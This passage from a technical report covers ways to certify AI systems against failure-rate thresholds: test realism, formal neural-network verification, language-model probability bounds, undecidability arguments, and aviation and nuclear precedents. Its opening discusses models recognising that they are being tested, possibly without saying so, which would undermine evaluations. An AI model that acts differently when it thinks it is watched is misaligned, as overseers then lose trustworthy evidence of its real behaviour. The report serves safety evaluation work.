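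It also helps to know what makes a model suspicious. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) used records of AISI staff's work with Claude Code, a programming agent, to separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surroundings. If a request to review safety code makes a model suspicious in tests, it will probably do so in real use too, so the test still represents that kind of use. Suspicion caused by an artificial file system would be a bigger problem, because that file system exists only in the test.

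Realistic tests solve only part of the problem. The figure of 2.6 refers to how often models say they are being tested, and a model could still recognise a test without saying so. The method also needs records of real use, which the assistant won't have before its launch. The company would have to use records from an earlier product, whose users never asked for things that product could not do. For agents, the recorded web pages and replies are also responses to what the old model did, and a new model that acts differently would need responses that nobody recorded.

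### Weighting user groups

If different groups of users send different inputs, testers can measure a failure probability for each group and combine them:

p = sum over all groups of (group's share of use) · (group's failure probability).

In the earlier example of medicine doses, the assistant's failure probability was 10^-7 for the public and 5 × 10^-4 in a hospital. If hospitals send one message in 1,000, the overall probability is 6 × 10^-7, which meets a threshold of 10^-6. If their share grows to 1 percent, the overall probability rises to 5.1 × 10^-6, which exceeds the threshold. The authority can update this calculation without new tests whenever the shares change.

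Even when the overall figure meets the threshold, hospital users face a risk 500 times above it. To protect them, an authority would have to apply the threshold to each group separately. Each group would then need 3 million tests without a failure, so 100 groups would need 300 million.

Weighting also works only for groups that testers can identify and whose members send a stable mix of inputs. It would not correct for a condition that occurs in all the groups, such as an unusual style of writing, unless testers knew to measure it.

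### Detecting inputs outside the certified scope

Another approach is to keep unfamiliar inputs away from the model. A detector compares each input with those in the tests, and the assistant declines the ones that look too different or passes them to a person. The certificate then covers only the inputs the detector lets through.

The detector has to be very accurate. Suppose that 1 percent of the assistant's inputs fall outside the certified scope and that it might fail on any of them. The detector must then miss no more than one such input in 10,000 to keep these failures below 10^-6 of all uses. It must also raise few false alarms. If it wrongly rejects 1 percent of ordinary inputs, it turns away almost 10,000 of them on a launch day with a million uses.

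Testers would need about 30,000 out-of-scope inputs, all correctly rejected, to show with 95 percent confidence that the detector misses no more than one in 10,000. Those inputs would have to resemble the unfamiliar ones that people will send, which testers cannot know in advance. A detector also does little about a model that recognises tests, because the model may recognise real use from ordinary requests. A company can therefore use a detector to enforce limits it can describe, such as a ban on questions in untested languages, but it will still need monitoring after release to learn about other problems.

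## What formal proof can certify

Formal verification means proving that a system satisfies a precisely stated property on every input in a stated set. The proof holds whichever of those inputs users send or attackers choose. Engineers can already do this for small neural networks. Verifying the general assistant would require a proof about a far larger network and a mathematical definition of a serious failure, and engineers have neither.

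### How a proof covers a whole range of inputs

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the total. One common choice, called ReLU, keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a network with one input x and two ReLU neurons:

first neuron = max(0, 1 + 2x)

second neuron = max(0, 1 − 2x)

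output = first neuron + second neuron.

Suppose that the output must never exceed 3.5 when x is between −1 and 1. Testers cannot try every such x, because there are infinitely many. But 1 + 2x is always between −1 and 3 in this range, so the first neuron is between 0 and 3. The same is true of the second neuron, so the output is between 0 and 6. These interval bounds hold for every such x, but they are too loose to prove the limit of 3.5, because they are calculated as if both neurons could be 3 at once. In fact, the first is 3 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1.

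The remedy is branching, which means splitting the range and repeating the calculation on each part:

| Range of x | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 6 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 3 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2 to 3 | 0 | 2 to 3 |

The negative half is a mirror image, so four ranges cover every x. The output never exceeds 3 in any of them, which proves the property.

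A verifier can also split the problem into cases by whether each neuron is on (positive) or off (zero). Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the output is a linear formula whose maximum is easy to find. Two neurons have four on-off patterns, and 300 neurons have 2^300, or about 10^90. In practice, many neurons stay on or stay off throughout the input range, so a verifier can skip most patterns.

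Better bounds reduce the need for branching. When x is between −1 and 1, the first neuron is never above the line 1.5 + 1.5x, and the second is never above 1.5 − 1.5x. Adding the two bounds cancels the x terms, which proves without branching that the output is at most 3. The strongest current tools combine linear bounds like these with branching.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds a proof or a counterexample. Interval bounds alone are sound but incomplete, since they failed to prove a true property in the example. Adding branches for every on-off pattern makes the method complete for ReLU networks.

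### What verifiers have settled

The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues tried a new verifier, Reluplex, on small networks for this job. One property they checked was that a network should not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

These 45 networks each have 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the encounter. Checking them against ten properties, some of which apply to only one network, gives 186 cases. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 three tools could settle all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per case. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample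 in the other 47.

The 2025 competition included much larger networks. Its winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN, had these results on some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters in the network | Cases settled |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 87.5% |
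| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 100% |

Network size is a poor guide to how hard verification is. The largest network, VGGNet-16, had only 18 cases, some of which allowed a change to just one pixel. A language model with 70 billion parameters is about 500 times as large. The vision transformers have the same basic design as language models but only two or three layers, and more than a third of their cases remained open. The designers of those cases had removed the easiest ones and nearly all those for which an attack program could find a counterexample, so the 62.5 percent resolved is the rate for the harder cases that were left.

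Progress has been steady. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that in the next competition the same tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or 94 percent.

A method can be sound while the program that implements it has bugs. In one 2025 benchmark, the designers had hidden a counterexample in each of the 50 cases, so every property was false, but two tools reported proofs, one for 12 cases and the other for 18. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 cases and α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so the two tools contradicted each other on at least 19 cases. Rounding explains some disagreements, because the same counterexample can give slightly different outputs on different hardware. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect or unsupported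 answer in the main track, including the winner, which gave one. An authority should therefore ask for agreement between independent tools, or for a proof that a separate program can check.

### What a robustness certificate says

In most of these cases the property is local robustness. The verifier takes one photograph, allows every colour value to change by a small amount, and tries to prove that the network's label stays the same.

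For a benchmark in the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks that developers had specially trained to be easy to verify. One network, which sorts small photographs into ten classes, labelled 83.5 percent of its test images correctly. For 66.0 percent of the images, the verifier proved that the network would still give the correct label if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. It reached its 1,000-second time limit on 6.6 percent. Across all six networks, it ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images, about 5 percent.

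Such a certificate does not cover even a second photograph of the same cat, because most of its values would differ from those of the first by far more than two steps. To say anything about new photographs, testers have to treat the 10,000 images as a sample from the operational distribution, with all the problems that involves. The figure of 66.0 percent is therefore a statistical estimate, even though each proof is exact.

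Formal proof can cover broader properties when the input consists of a few physical quantities. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole regions of possible encounters, and another benchmark requires safety in every state of simple control systems with two to six variables.

Text is harder because there is no obvious way to describe all the small changes to a sentence. The safeNLP benchmark uses a separate language model to turn each sentence into a point with 30 coordinates. Each box in the benchmark is the smallest one that contains the points for many generated rewordings of a sentence, and the goal is to prove that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved this for 433 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 647. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. A rewording that nobody generated may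 also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

### Randomised smoothing

Jeremy Cohen and colleagues showed in 2019 how to certify networks too large for these verifiers, at the price of a small chance of error. Their method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to an image many times, asks the network to label each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has a share q above one half, that label is guaranteed to stay the winner for any change to the image smaller than

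σ · z(q),

where z(q) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability q. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.

Changing the image shifts all its noisy copies by the same distance. The winning label's share of the copies falls fastest when the boundary between labels is flat and at right angles to the shift. The formula comes from this worst case, in which the share stays above one half until the shift reaches σ · z(q).

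Suppose σ is 0.25, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, and the network labels all of 1,000 noisy copies "cat". By the same arithmetic as in the zero-failure bound, q is at least 0.9954 with 99 percent confidence, so the certified distance is 0.65. In an image of 32 by 32 pixels, a change of that size could shift every colour value by about 3 steps out of 255. With 100,000 copies, all labelled "cat", the distance rises only to 0.98.

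Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it works on networks of any size. Its guarantee covers every change to an image within a given distance, whereas a statistical robustness test such as RoMA estimates how often random changes alter the answer. However, the certificate applies to the smoothed system, so the company would have to run the network many times for every image it labels in real use. Each certificate also covers only inputs within that distance of one image.

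### Bounds on a language model's answers

A language model's answer to one prompt is a probability distribution over texts, so a verifier has to bound a probability. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh et al., 2025) describes a way to bound the probability that an answer satisfies a given rule. The rule can be any program that checks a finished answer and always returns the same verdict on it.

BEAVER builds a tree of possible answers. It starts with the empty answer and repeatedly takes the most probable text it has not yet processed. If the text is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probability of every next token, and adds each continuation to the tree. If the text is a finished answer, BEAVER checks it against the rule.

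Suppose a prompt asks for someone's email address and the rule forbids revealing it. Partway through its search, BEAVER has found finished answers that obey the rule with a total probability of 0.55, and others that break it with a total probability of 0.25. The remaining 0.20 is not yet settled, so the probability of obeying the rule is between 0.55 and 0.75. These bounds hold with certainty, not just at some confidence level, and they tighten as the search continues. The one-sided method of Nazeri and colleagues can show only that a prompt is unsafe.

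Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on five open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, for toxic language, insecure code and leaked email addresses. They called a prompt risky if the model had less than a 90 percent chance of obeying the relevant rule. They compared BEAVER with a method that samples whole answers and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones it has seen. On toxic language, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as the sampling method did, with less than a quarter as many runs of the model. For Llama-3.3-70B, it proved 279 of 300 prompts risky, while the sampling method proved 34. On insecure code, BEAVER proved only 1.2 times as many prompts risky as the sampling method.

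For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the toxicity test proved 93 prompts risky and 74 safe, and left 133 undecided. "Safe" is also a weak label, since a prompt could receive it even if the model broke the rule in almost one answer in ten. To show that a prompt's elicitation probability is below 10^-6, BEAVER would have to settle all but a millionth of the probability. But in these experiments it set aside up to 1 percent of the probability at each step to save memory, and had to count that portion as unsettled.

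Answer length is a more basic obstacle. The answers had at most 16 or 32 tokens, which is a sentence or two. If every token in the most likely answer has a probability of 0.9, a 32-token answer has a probability of about 3 percent, but a 500-token answer has a probability of about 10^-23. The probability is then spread over so many answers that no search could check enough of them to account for much of the total. For models that write a long chain of reasoning before answering, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled chains and computed bounds only for the answer that follows a given chain.

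### From one prompt to all prompts

Checking every possible prompt is infeasible, so Wadhwa and colleagues drew prompts at random and applied BEAVER to each. From 300 prompts, they concluded with 95 percent confidence that, for each of the five models, at least 42 percent of the hostile contexts in their email test were risky.

Proving bounds one prompt at a time works well for showing that a model is bad, but showing that the assistant is good would take as many prompts as ordinary testing. Suppose the company draws 3 million prompts from the operational distribution, and a much stronger version of BEAVER proves that each has an elicitation probability of at most 10^-6. By the zero-failure bound, the authority can be 95 percent confident that at most one prompt in a million exceeds that level. Even if those prompts always cause failures, the overall failure probability p is then at most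 about 2 × 10^-6. Ordinary testing with 3 million prompts, one answer to each and no failures gives a bound of 10^-6, so proofs covering every possible answer do not reduce the number of prompts needed.

Processing 3 million prompts is manageable. For most of the models, BEAVER took less than 25 minutes to process 300 prompts on one processor. At that rate, 3 million would take at most 174 days on one processor, or two days on a hundred. But that speed was for very short answers and a 90 percent standard.

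The exact bounds are more useful when an authority cares about particular prompts. It could list a thousand requests that the assistant must refuse and ask for a proved bound on each. These bounds would also cover answers too rare to turn up in a sample. Each proof would apply only to the wording, model version and temperature tested.

### Whether undecidability rules out certificates

Some theorists argue that no amount of computing power would be enough to certify an AI system as safe, because safety is undecidable. They start from Rice's theorem of 1953, which covers properties of what a program does rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has the property.

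No safety checker can give the right answer for every program. For any program M, one can build a second program that runs M without any outside effects and then does something forbidden if M stops. The second program is unsafe exactly when M stops, so a perfect safety checker could tell whether any program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies this to advanced AI. The argument has three main premises:

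1. A generally intelligent system can carry out any computation and can rewrite itself.
2. A verifier must give the right answer for every such system.
3. A verifier must always give an answer, and within a practical amount of time.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes from these that no verifier can exist, and that no algorithm can tell in general whether a safe system will still be safe after it next changes itself.

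*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, November 2026) weakened the third premise. A gatekeeper may search for any length of time, but it can approve a program only on finite evidence that a machine can check. Watching a program can prove that it broke the rule "never perform the forbidden action", but no system of evidence can clear every safe program, because a finite record does not settle what happens next. For example, a program might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and perform the forbidden action if it finds one. That program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem since 1742, is true.

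For any set of sound rules, Pérez-Acle also constructs a safe program that the rules cannot approve. The program searches for evidence that the rules approve it and misbehaves if it finds any. Sound rules never approve a program that misbehaves, so they cannot approve this one, and it never finds the evidence that would make it misbehave.

The theorems are correct, but each premise is open to challenge when the aim is to certify one product. A language model with fixed weights, a limited context and a maximum answer length has limited time and memory. It is a finite function, so a computer could in principle go through all its inputs and add up the probabilities. The question is therefore decidable, although there are far too many inputs to check this way in practice. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a single fixed system is decidable in principle, but objects that a certificate would have to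 hold for whatever the system turns itself into. An authority can avoid this problem by certifying one version and requiring a new certificate after each change. This works less well for an agent that writes and runs its own programs, because its behaviour depends on code that did not exist when the authority issued the certificate.

Pérez-Acle adds that a finite problem may still be infeasible. If programs may run for T steps, a checker that is right about all of them must take about T steps on at least one. Otherwise, a program could run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted. A machine with m bits of memory can go through 2^m states, so checking every such machine could take about 2^m steps. But the argument requires a program that can run the checker. A small network like those in ACAS Xu cannot, because it only performs a fixed, short calculation.

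A verifier also does not need to handle every system. Rice's theorem does not rule out a proof for a particular program, and a builder can choose to build only programs that have one. Gumbau Mezquita reports that Melo and colleagues made this argument in 2025 and proposed restricting AI to finite designs that are certain to stop. This restriction may limit how general a system can be. Gumbau Mezquita argues that only narrow systems can have a lasting certificate, which would exclude the general assistant but not its payment monitor.

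Finally, a verifier may refuse some safe systems, as certifiers often do when the evidence is too weak. Pérez-Acle shows that such a verifier needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. The list may include or omit other safe programs. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the hard cases were rare, and they mattered mainly when someone had designed a program to defeat the verifier.

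### What verification costs

For existing neural networks, computation time is a more pressing obstacle than undecidability. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a given range makes a ReLU network violate a specified property. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network, but finding one is as hard as solving any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

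One of the competition's benchmarks shows why by turning logic puzzles called 3-SAT into networks. Solving a 3-SAT puzzle means setting variables to true or false so that every condition in a list of short conditions holds. In the network, each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and the hidden neurons check the conditions. The network has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast verifier for all networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly. In 2025, three tools settled all 100 of these networks, which encoded puzzles with up to 100 variables, while three others settled fewer than half.

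Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that proving a policy safe is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-completeness for showing that no counterexample exists. Yao also argues that the computation needed for verification grows exponentially with capability, and that checking a powerful AI could take longer than the age of the universe.

Completeness of this kind does not by itself imply exponential running time. If P and NP are different, as most experts believe, no algorithm settles every case in polynomial time, meaning time limited by a fixed power of the problem's size. But an algorithm could still have a running time between polynomial and exponential, such as 2^√n. To rule this out, researchers usually assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that 3-SAT takes at least c^n steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above 1.

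That assumption is false. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-made refutation with a machine-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published an algorithm for 3-SAT whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. Anyone who claims that network verification must take exponential time now needs a different argument.

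The refutation does not provide a fast verifier, however. Translating a network into a 3-SAT puzzle can make the problem much larger. If a network with 300 neurons becomes a puzzle with a million variables, an algorithm that takes 2^√n steps for n variables would need 2^1,000 steps, far more than the 2^300 needed to try every on-off pattern. P versus NP is still open, so nobody has ruled out a polynomial-time verifier or found one. Pérez-Acle's result about programs with a time limit is unaffected, because its proof does not rely on the hypothesis.

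These results all concern the worst case, so they do not predict how hard a particular network will be to verify. For example, α,β-CROWN settled every case for a network with 138 million parameters but failed to settle more than a third of the cases for networks 2,000 times smaller. Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, though the best of the six such networks in Kaulen's benchmark still mislabelled about one photograph in seven.

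### The specification gap

Even with unlimited computing power, the authority would have to tell the verifier exactly what counts as a serious failure. For neural networks that help run a power grid, engineers can take that definition from physics. The flow on each line must stay within its limits, and the power entering each junction must match the power leaving it.

A formula that covers only the prompt and the answer cannot define "causes no harm". The answer "Take two tablets" can be right for an adult and dangerous for a child, and the prompt may not say who is asking. A formal definition would also have to describe the person, the medicine and what the person does after reading the answer.

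Developers can use a program to judge answers instead of defining harm formally, but the proof then covers only that program's judgments. Wadhwa and colleagues' rule for the email test forbids 3,294 specific email addresses, so an answer that revealed someone's home address would satisfy it. Their toxicity rule forbids any answer that the Detoxify classifier scores at 0.5 or higher. They accept that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that their guarantees depend on the chosen rule.

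Yao uses this gap to argue that machine learning in general cannot be made safe. Developers use machine learning for tasks whose rules they cannot fully write down. Yao argues that teaching a model to be safe requires examples that cover all those rules, which nobody can produce without already knowing the rules. But the same reasoning would rule out learning to recognise cats. Nobody can write down the rules for that either, and networks still learn to do it well from incomplete examples. The argument is much stronger against formal proof, because verification requires a written rule.

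Narrow rules such as the payment limit avoid the problem. If the rule itself is right, a proof that the monitor enforces it would justify a high probability of perfection. But a narrow rule can fail to prevent the harm it was written to prevent. For example, a monitor that provably blocks every payment above 1,000 pounds will still allow a thousand payments of 999 pounds.

### Guaranteed safe AI

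In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed extending formal guarantees to powerful AI. Their paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describes a system with three parts. A world model predicts mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as an upper limit on the chance of a harmful effect.

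A world model that includes people addresses the specification gap, because it makes rules about effects on people precise. The difficulty is then building that model. Engineers already have equations for temperature, pressure and flow in a chemical plant, but a world model for the assistant would have to predict what millions of readers do with medical advice.

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, that a proof establishes facts about a model of the world. He argued that for the most worrying threats, such as engineered diseases, nobody can build a sufficiently accurate model or measure the starting conditions well enough. He also doubted that advances in AI would help with verification in time.

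Supporters can reply that the world model may include its own uncertainty, and that a cautious system can fall back on a safe action when its predictions are too uncertain. This is convincing for a plant that operators can shut down, but less so for a general assistant, which would be uncertain about the effects of most of its answers and might refuse nearly everything. The programme therefore looks most promising for AI that controls equipment that engineers already understand.

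### Proofs written by AI

Dickson's doubt about help from AI now looks too pessimistic, at least for the mathematical part of the work. Formal proofs used to be laborious. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that verifying seL4, a small operating system core of about 9,000 lines of code, had taken about 20 person-years. AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of research-level mathematics, including the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

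AI agents can write verifiers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built a tool called Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and entered it in the 2026 competition. It came second of 13. In the main track, it settled only 56 fewer cases than the winner and gave no incorrect answers.

When an AI writes a machine-checked proof, nobody has to trust the AI, because a small checking program confirms every step. Even a model suspected of deception could supply a proof about another system, because a false proof would fail the check. Vibecheck, like most neural network verifiers, reports a verdict without a proof that others can check. The competition's organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

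As proofs become easier to produce, it should become practical to verify much more of the ordinary software around a model, such as payment monitors, access controls and the code that limits what an agent can reach. People would still have to read the statement each proof establishes, because an AI could write a valid proof of a rule that omits the thousand small payments, and the proof checker would accept it.

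Once testers have seen the assistant give dangerous advice, no one can prove that it never does. A claim that p is below 10^-6 could still be true, but stating it formally requires defining the operational distribution and the judge mathematically.

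## Choosing an acceptable failure rate and certifying against it

An authority cannot determine by testing whether its threshold θ should be 10^-6 or 10^-9. The aviation and nuclear power industries chose their figures decades ago, using accident records, assumptions and judgments about how much risk people should bear.

### Where 10^-9 comes from

American aviation rules treat a failure as catastrophic if it would prevent safe flight and landing. Such a failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects it during the whole life of all aircraft of one type. Rushby turns this wording into a number. Suppose that 100 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, which makes about 10^7 hours in total. If each of ten subsystems could fail catastrophically in ten ways, 100 possible failures have to share the allowance, and each gets

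1 / (10^7 × 100) = 10^-9 per flight hour.

If all 100 were exactly at this limit, the fleet would still have a 63 percent chance of at least one catastrophic failure, so most of them need to be well below it.

The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), a former body of European regulators, reached the same figure from accident records. According to the JAA's *System Design and Analysis*, serious accidents were happening about once per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. New designs should do no worse, which gives a limit of 10^-7 per hour for all systems together. But nobody could check that total without first analysing every system, so the JAA assumed, "arbitrarily", that there were about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the limit, 10^-9 per hour.

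Neither route gives a usable failure rate for the general assistant, which has no accident record and far more exposure than a fleet of aircraft. At a billion uses a day, it would have 3.65 × 10^11 uses a year. If an authority allowed at most one expected disaster a year and split that allowance equally among 100 kinds of disaster, the acceptable probability of each kind would be less than 3 × 10^-14 per use.

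Aircraft engineers can support a claim of 10^-9 without a billion hours of testing because they can combine failure rates they can measure. If either of two independent pumps would keep the aircraft flying, and each fails about once in 32,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about 10^-9. The JAA's guidance also requires that no single failure should prevent safe flight and landing, however improbable. A long service record in which a component has never failed in a certain way "can never be enough" to show that such a failure is extremely improbable.

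The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the American regulator's current guidance, exempts some aircraft emergency evacuation equipment from the failure-rate limit because evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine the probabilities. Manufacturers must instead include particular design features or pass specific reliability tests. Uses of a general AI assistant vary even more than evacuations do.

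### Two limits and a duty between them

British nuclear regulation uses two limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives them as a risk of death of 10^-4 per plant per year, above which the risk is unacceptable, and 10^-6, below which it is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which in British practice means making every improvement whose cost is not grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes.

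Suppose an authority set limits of 10^-5 and 10^-7 for the assistant, and its failure probability p was 10^-6. With a single threshold of 10^-5, the assistant would pass and the company could stop improving it. Under the British rule, the company would have to install a cheap filter that would halve the number of serious failures. At a billion uses a day, the filter would prevent 500 serious failures a day.

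The exact upper limit matters less under this rule, because a system just below it still has to improve. But the authority has to judge what is practicable, which requires knowing what safer methods exist and what they cost. For AI, what is practicable may change within months.

### What aviation requires of software

Aviation's 10^-9 failure rate applies to aircraft systems, and regulators do not ask developers to measure it for software. The JAA guidance excluded software from its numerical methods because nobody could feasibly assess the number or kinds of errors that remain after testing. Under the current software standard, DO-178C, developing software to one of its levels "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software" (quoted in Daniels and Tudor, 2022, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*).

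As in the older DO-178B, developers must do more work where a failure could be more severe. Suppose that an alarm should sound if an aircraft is low and its wheels are up. At level B, for hazardous failures, developers must test at least one case in which the alarm sounds and one in which it stays silent. At level A, for catastrophic failures, they must also show that each condition matters by itself, which takes a third case:

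| Aircraft low | Wheels up | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Sounds |
| Yes | No | Silent |
| No | Yes | Silent |

The third case may expose a programming mistake. But developers choose such cases to exercise the code, not to match how often pilots meet them, so the results can't be used to estimate a failure rate. In 2009, Rushby put the practical limit for measuring software failure rates by realistic testing at about 10^-4.

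Aviation gives only partial support for certifying AI by numbers. Levy and Perl cite the 10^-9 requirement as proof that verifiable numerical thresholds are possible for highly complex systems, and report that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under the DO-178 standards. Aviation does show that certification of a complex machine can be organised around a published number. But its software record is evidence for careful development and review, not for statistical testing. Levy and Perl acknowledge that DO-178C relies on inspecting the code, which reveals little about a neural network. Their proposal to certify a network based on its measured failure rate therefore has no precedent in aviation software.

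Other industries are more willing to use statistics. An advisory annex to IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, gives the number of hours that existing software would need to have run without a failure. For the most demanding safety level in continuous operation, the figure is 3 billion hours at 95 percent confidence.

Daniels and Tudor object that a program's chance of failing can change from one run to the next. In their example, a program that cannot handle 29 February starts on 1 March 2016 and runs perfectly for 35,040 hours before it fails. The zero-failure bound after that run is about one failure in 12,000 hours, and the program's actual rate of one failure every four years is well below that. The bound is correct as a long-run average, but it does not show that every copy of the program will fail on the same day.

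### A two-stage certificate

In April 2026 Levy and Perl proposed separating the choice of an acceptable failure rate from the testing against it. In the first stage, a public authority publishes the maximum acceptable failure rate, θ, and an input domain, which is the range of variation in wording, formatting or sensor noise within which the system must behave consistently. They compare choosing θ to setting a speed limit, which means accepting some accidents in return for mobility. In the second stage, testers calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate without access to the model's internals. The system passes only if this bound is no higher than θ.

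The second stage relies on RoMA, a method that Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, developed for networks that sort images into categories. Such a network gives every possible label a confidence score and chooses the label with the highest one. RoMA starts from one image and has four steps:

1. Make about 1,000 copies of the image, each with small random changes.
2. Run the network on every copy and record the highest score it gives to any wrong label.
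3. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they do not, apply a mathematical transformation that often makes them normal, and test again. If that fails too, stop without a result.
4. Calculate how many standard deviations a chosen cutoff lies above the average score, and read off the normal curve how often a score would exceed it.

In one example, the scores averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059, and the cutoff was 0.6. The cutoff is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, and about 4 percent of a normal curve lies beyond that point. RoMA therefore estimates that 4 percent of such small changes would make the network choose a wrong label with more than 60 percent confidence. Levy and Katz do not count less confident mistakes because they expect the system to warn its operator about those.

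The method can apparently measure failure rates far too low to observe directly. If the cutoff were six standard deviations above the average, the curve would give a failure rate of about 10^-9 from only 1,000 copies.

A second tool, *gRoMA*, extends the method from single images to whole categories. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) ran RoMA on 100 photographs from each of ten categories and averaged the results for each category. In this version, a change counts as harmless if it shifts the network's confidence in the category by less than 0.07. The share of harmless changes was 99.91 percent for aeroplanes and 99.52 percent for cats and ships.

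These percentages exclude unaltered photographs that the network mislabels, because gRoMA skips them. This network mislabelled 6.3 percent of its test images. An authority that took the scores as failure rates would put the rate below half a percent and overlook errors more than ten times as common.

The stated margin of error is also too optimistic. The tool uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires the range in which each result can lie. For the demonstration, the researchers estimated this range from the sample, as five standard deviations on either side, and calculated that the chance of an error above five percentage points was at most 0.16 percent. But each result could in principle lie anywhere between 0 and 1. With that range, the inequality guarantees only that an average of 100 photographs has at most a 61 percent chance of being more than five points too high.

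### How far the normal curve can be trusted

The main evidence for RoMA's accuracy is a comparison with exact counts in *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025). The exact counts came from an algorithm that divides a network's input range into ever smaller regions until it has classified all of them as safe or unsafe. On six small artificial networks, RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the exact result. The algorithm did not finish within 24 hours on any of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, so the study provides no comparison for them.

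All six networks failed often, at rates from 10.6 to 95 percent. At such rates, counting the failures among 1,000 random inputs would typically be off by no more than about 1.6 percentage points, so the comparison doesn't show that fitting a curve helps. It also gives no evidence about rare failures, because an error of one percentage point is ten million times a threshold of 10^-9.

The same study applied RoMA to two versions of a small language model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. When the researchers introduced typing errors, the scores did not follow a normal curve even after the transformation. The estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the true figures, but failures were again common, at about 5 to 6 percent.

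A slight departure from the normal curve can greatly change the estimated failure rate far out in the tail. Suppose the scores follow a Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails. A test on 1,000 scores would often fail to distinguish it from a normal curve. At six standard deviations above the average, the normal curve gives a failure rate of 10^-9, but the true rate would be about 4 × 10^-7, roughly 400 times higher.

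A small cluster of failures would be worse. Suppose that one change in 10,000 puts a bright spot over a pedestrian's face and makes the network mislabel the image, while the scores for all other changes follow a normal distribution. There is a 90 percent chance that 1,000 changed copies include no such spot. The scores would then fit a bell curve, and the testers would report a failure rate of 10^-9, although the true rate is 10^-4. Daniels and Tudor give a similar warning about finance, where models based on the normal curve underestimated the chance of a crash.

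The scores are also rarely normal to begin with. In Levy and Katz's experiments, fewer than 13 percent of 10,000 images gave normal scores before the transformation. In one run, RoMA returned no result for almost a tenth of the images. Levy and Perl suggest that testers in this situation either count every case, which is feasible only for small input domains, or look for a narrower domain where the scores are normal. They would require the certificate to flag the parts left out. But the system might be most dangerous in those parts, and the authority would have chosen the original domain because people need protection throughout it.

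### The emergency braking example

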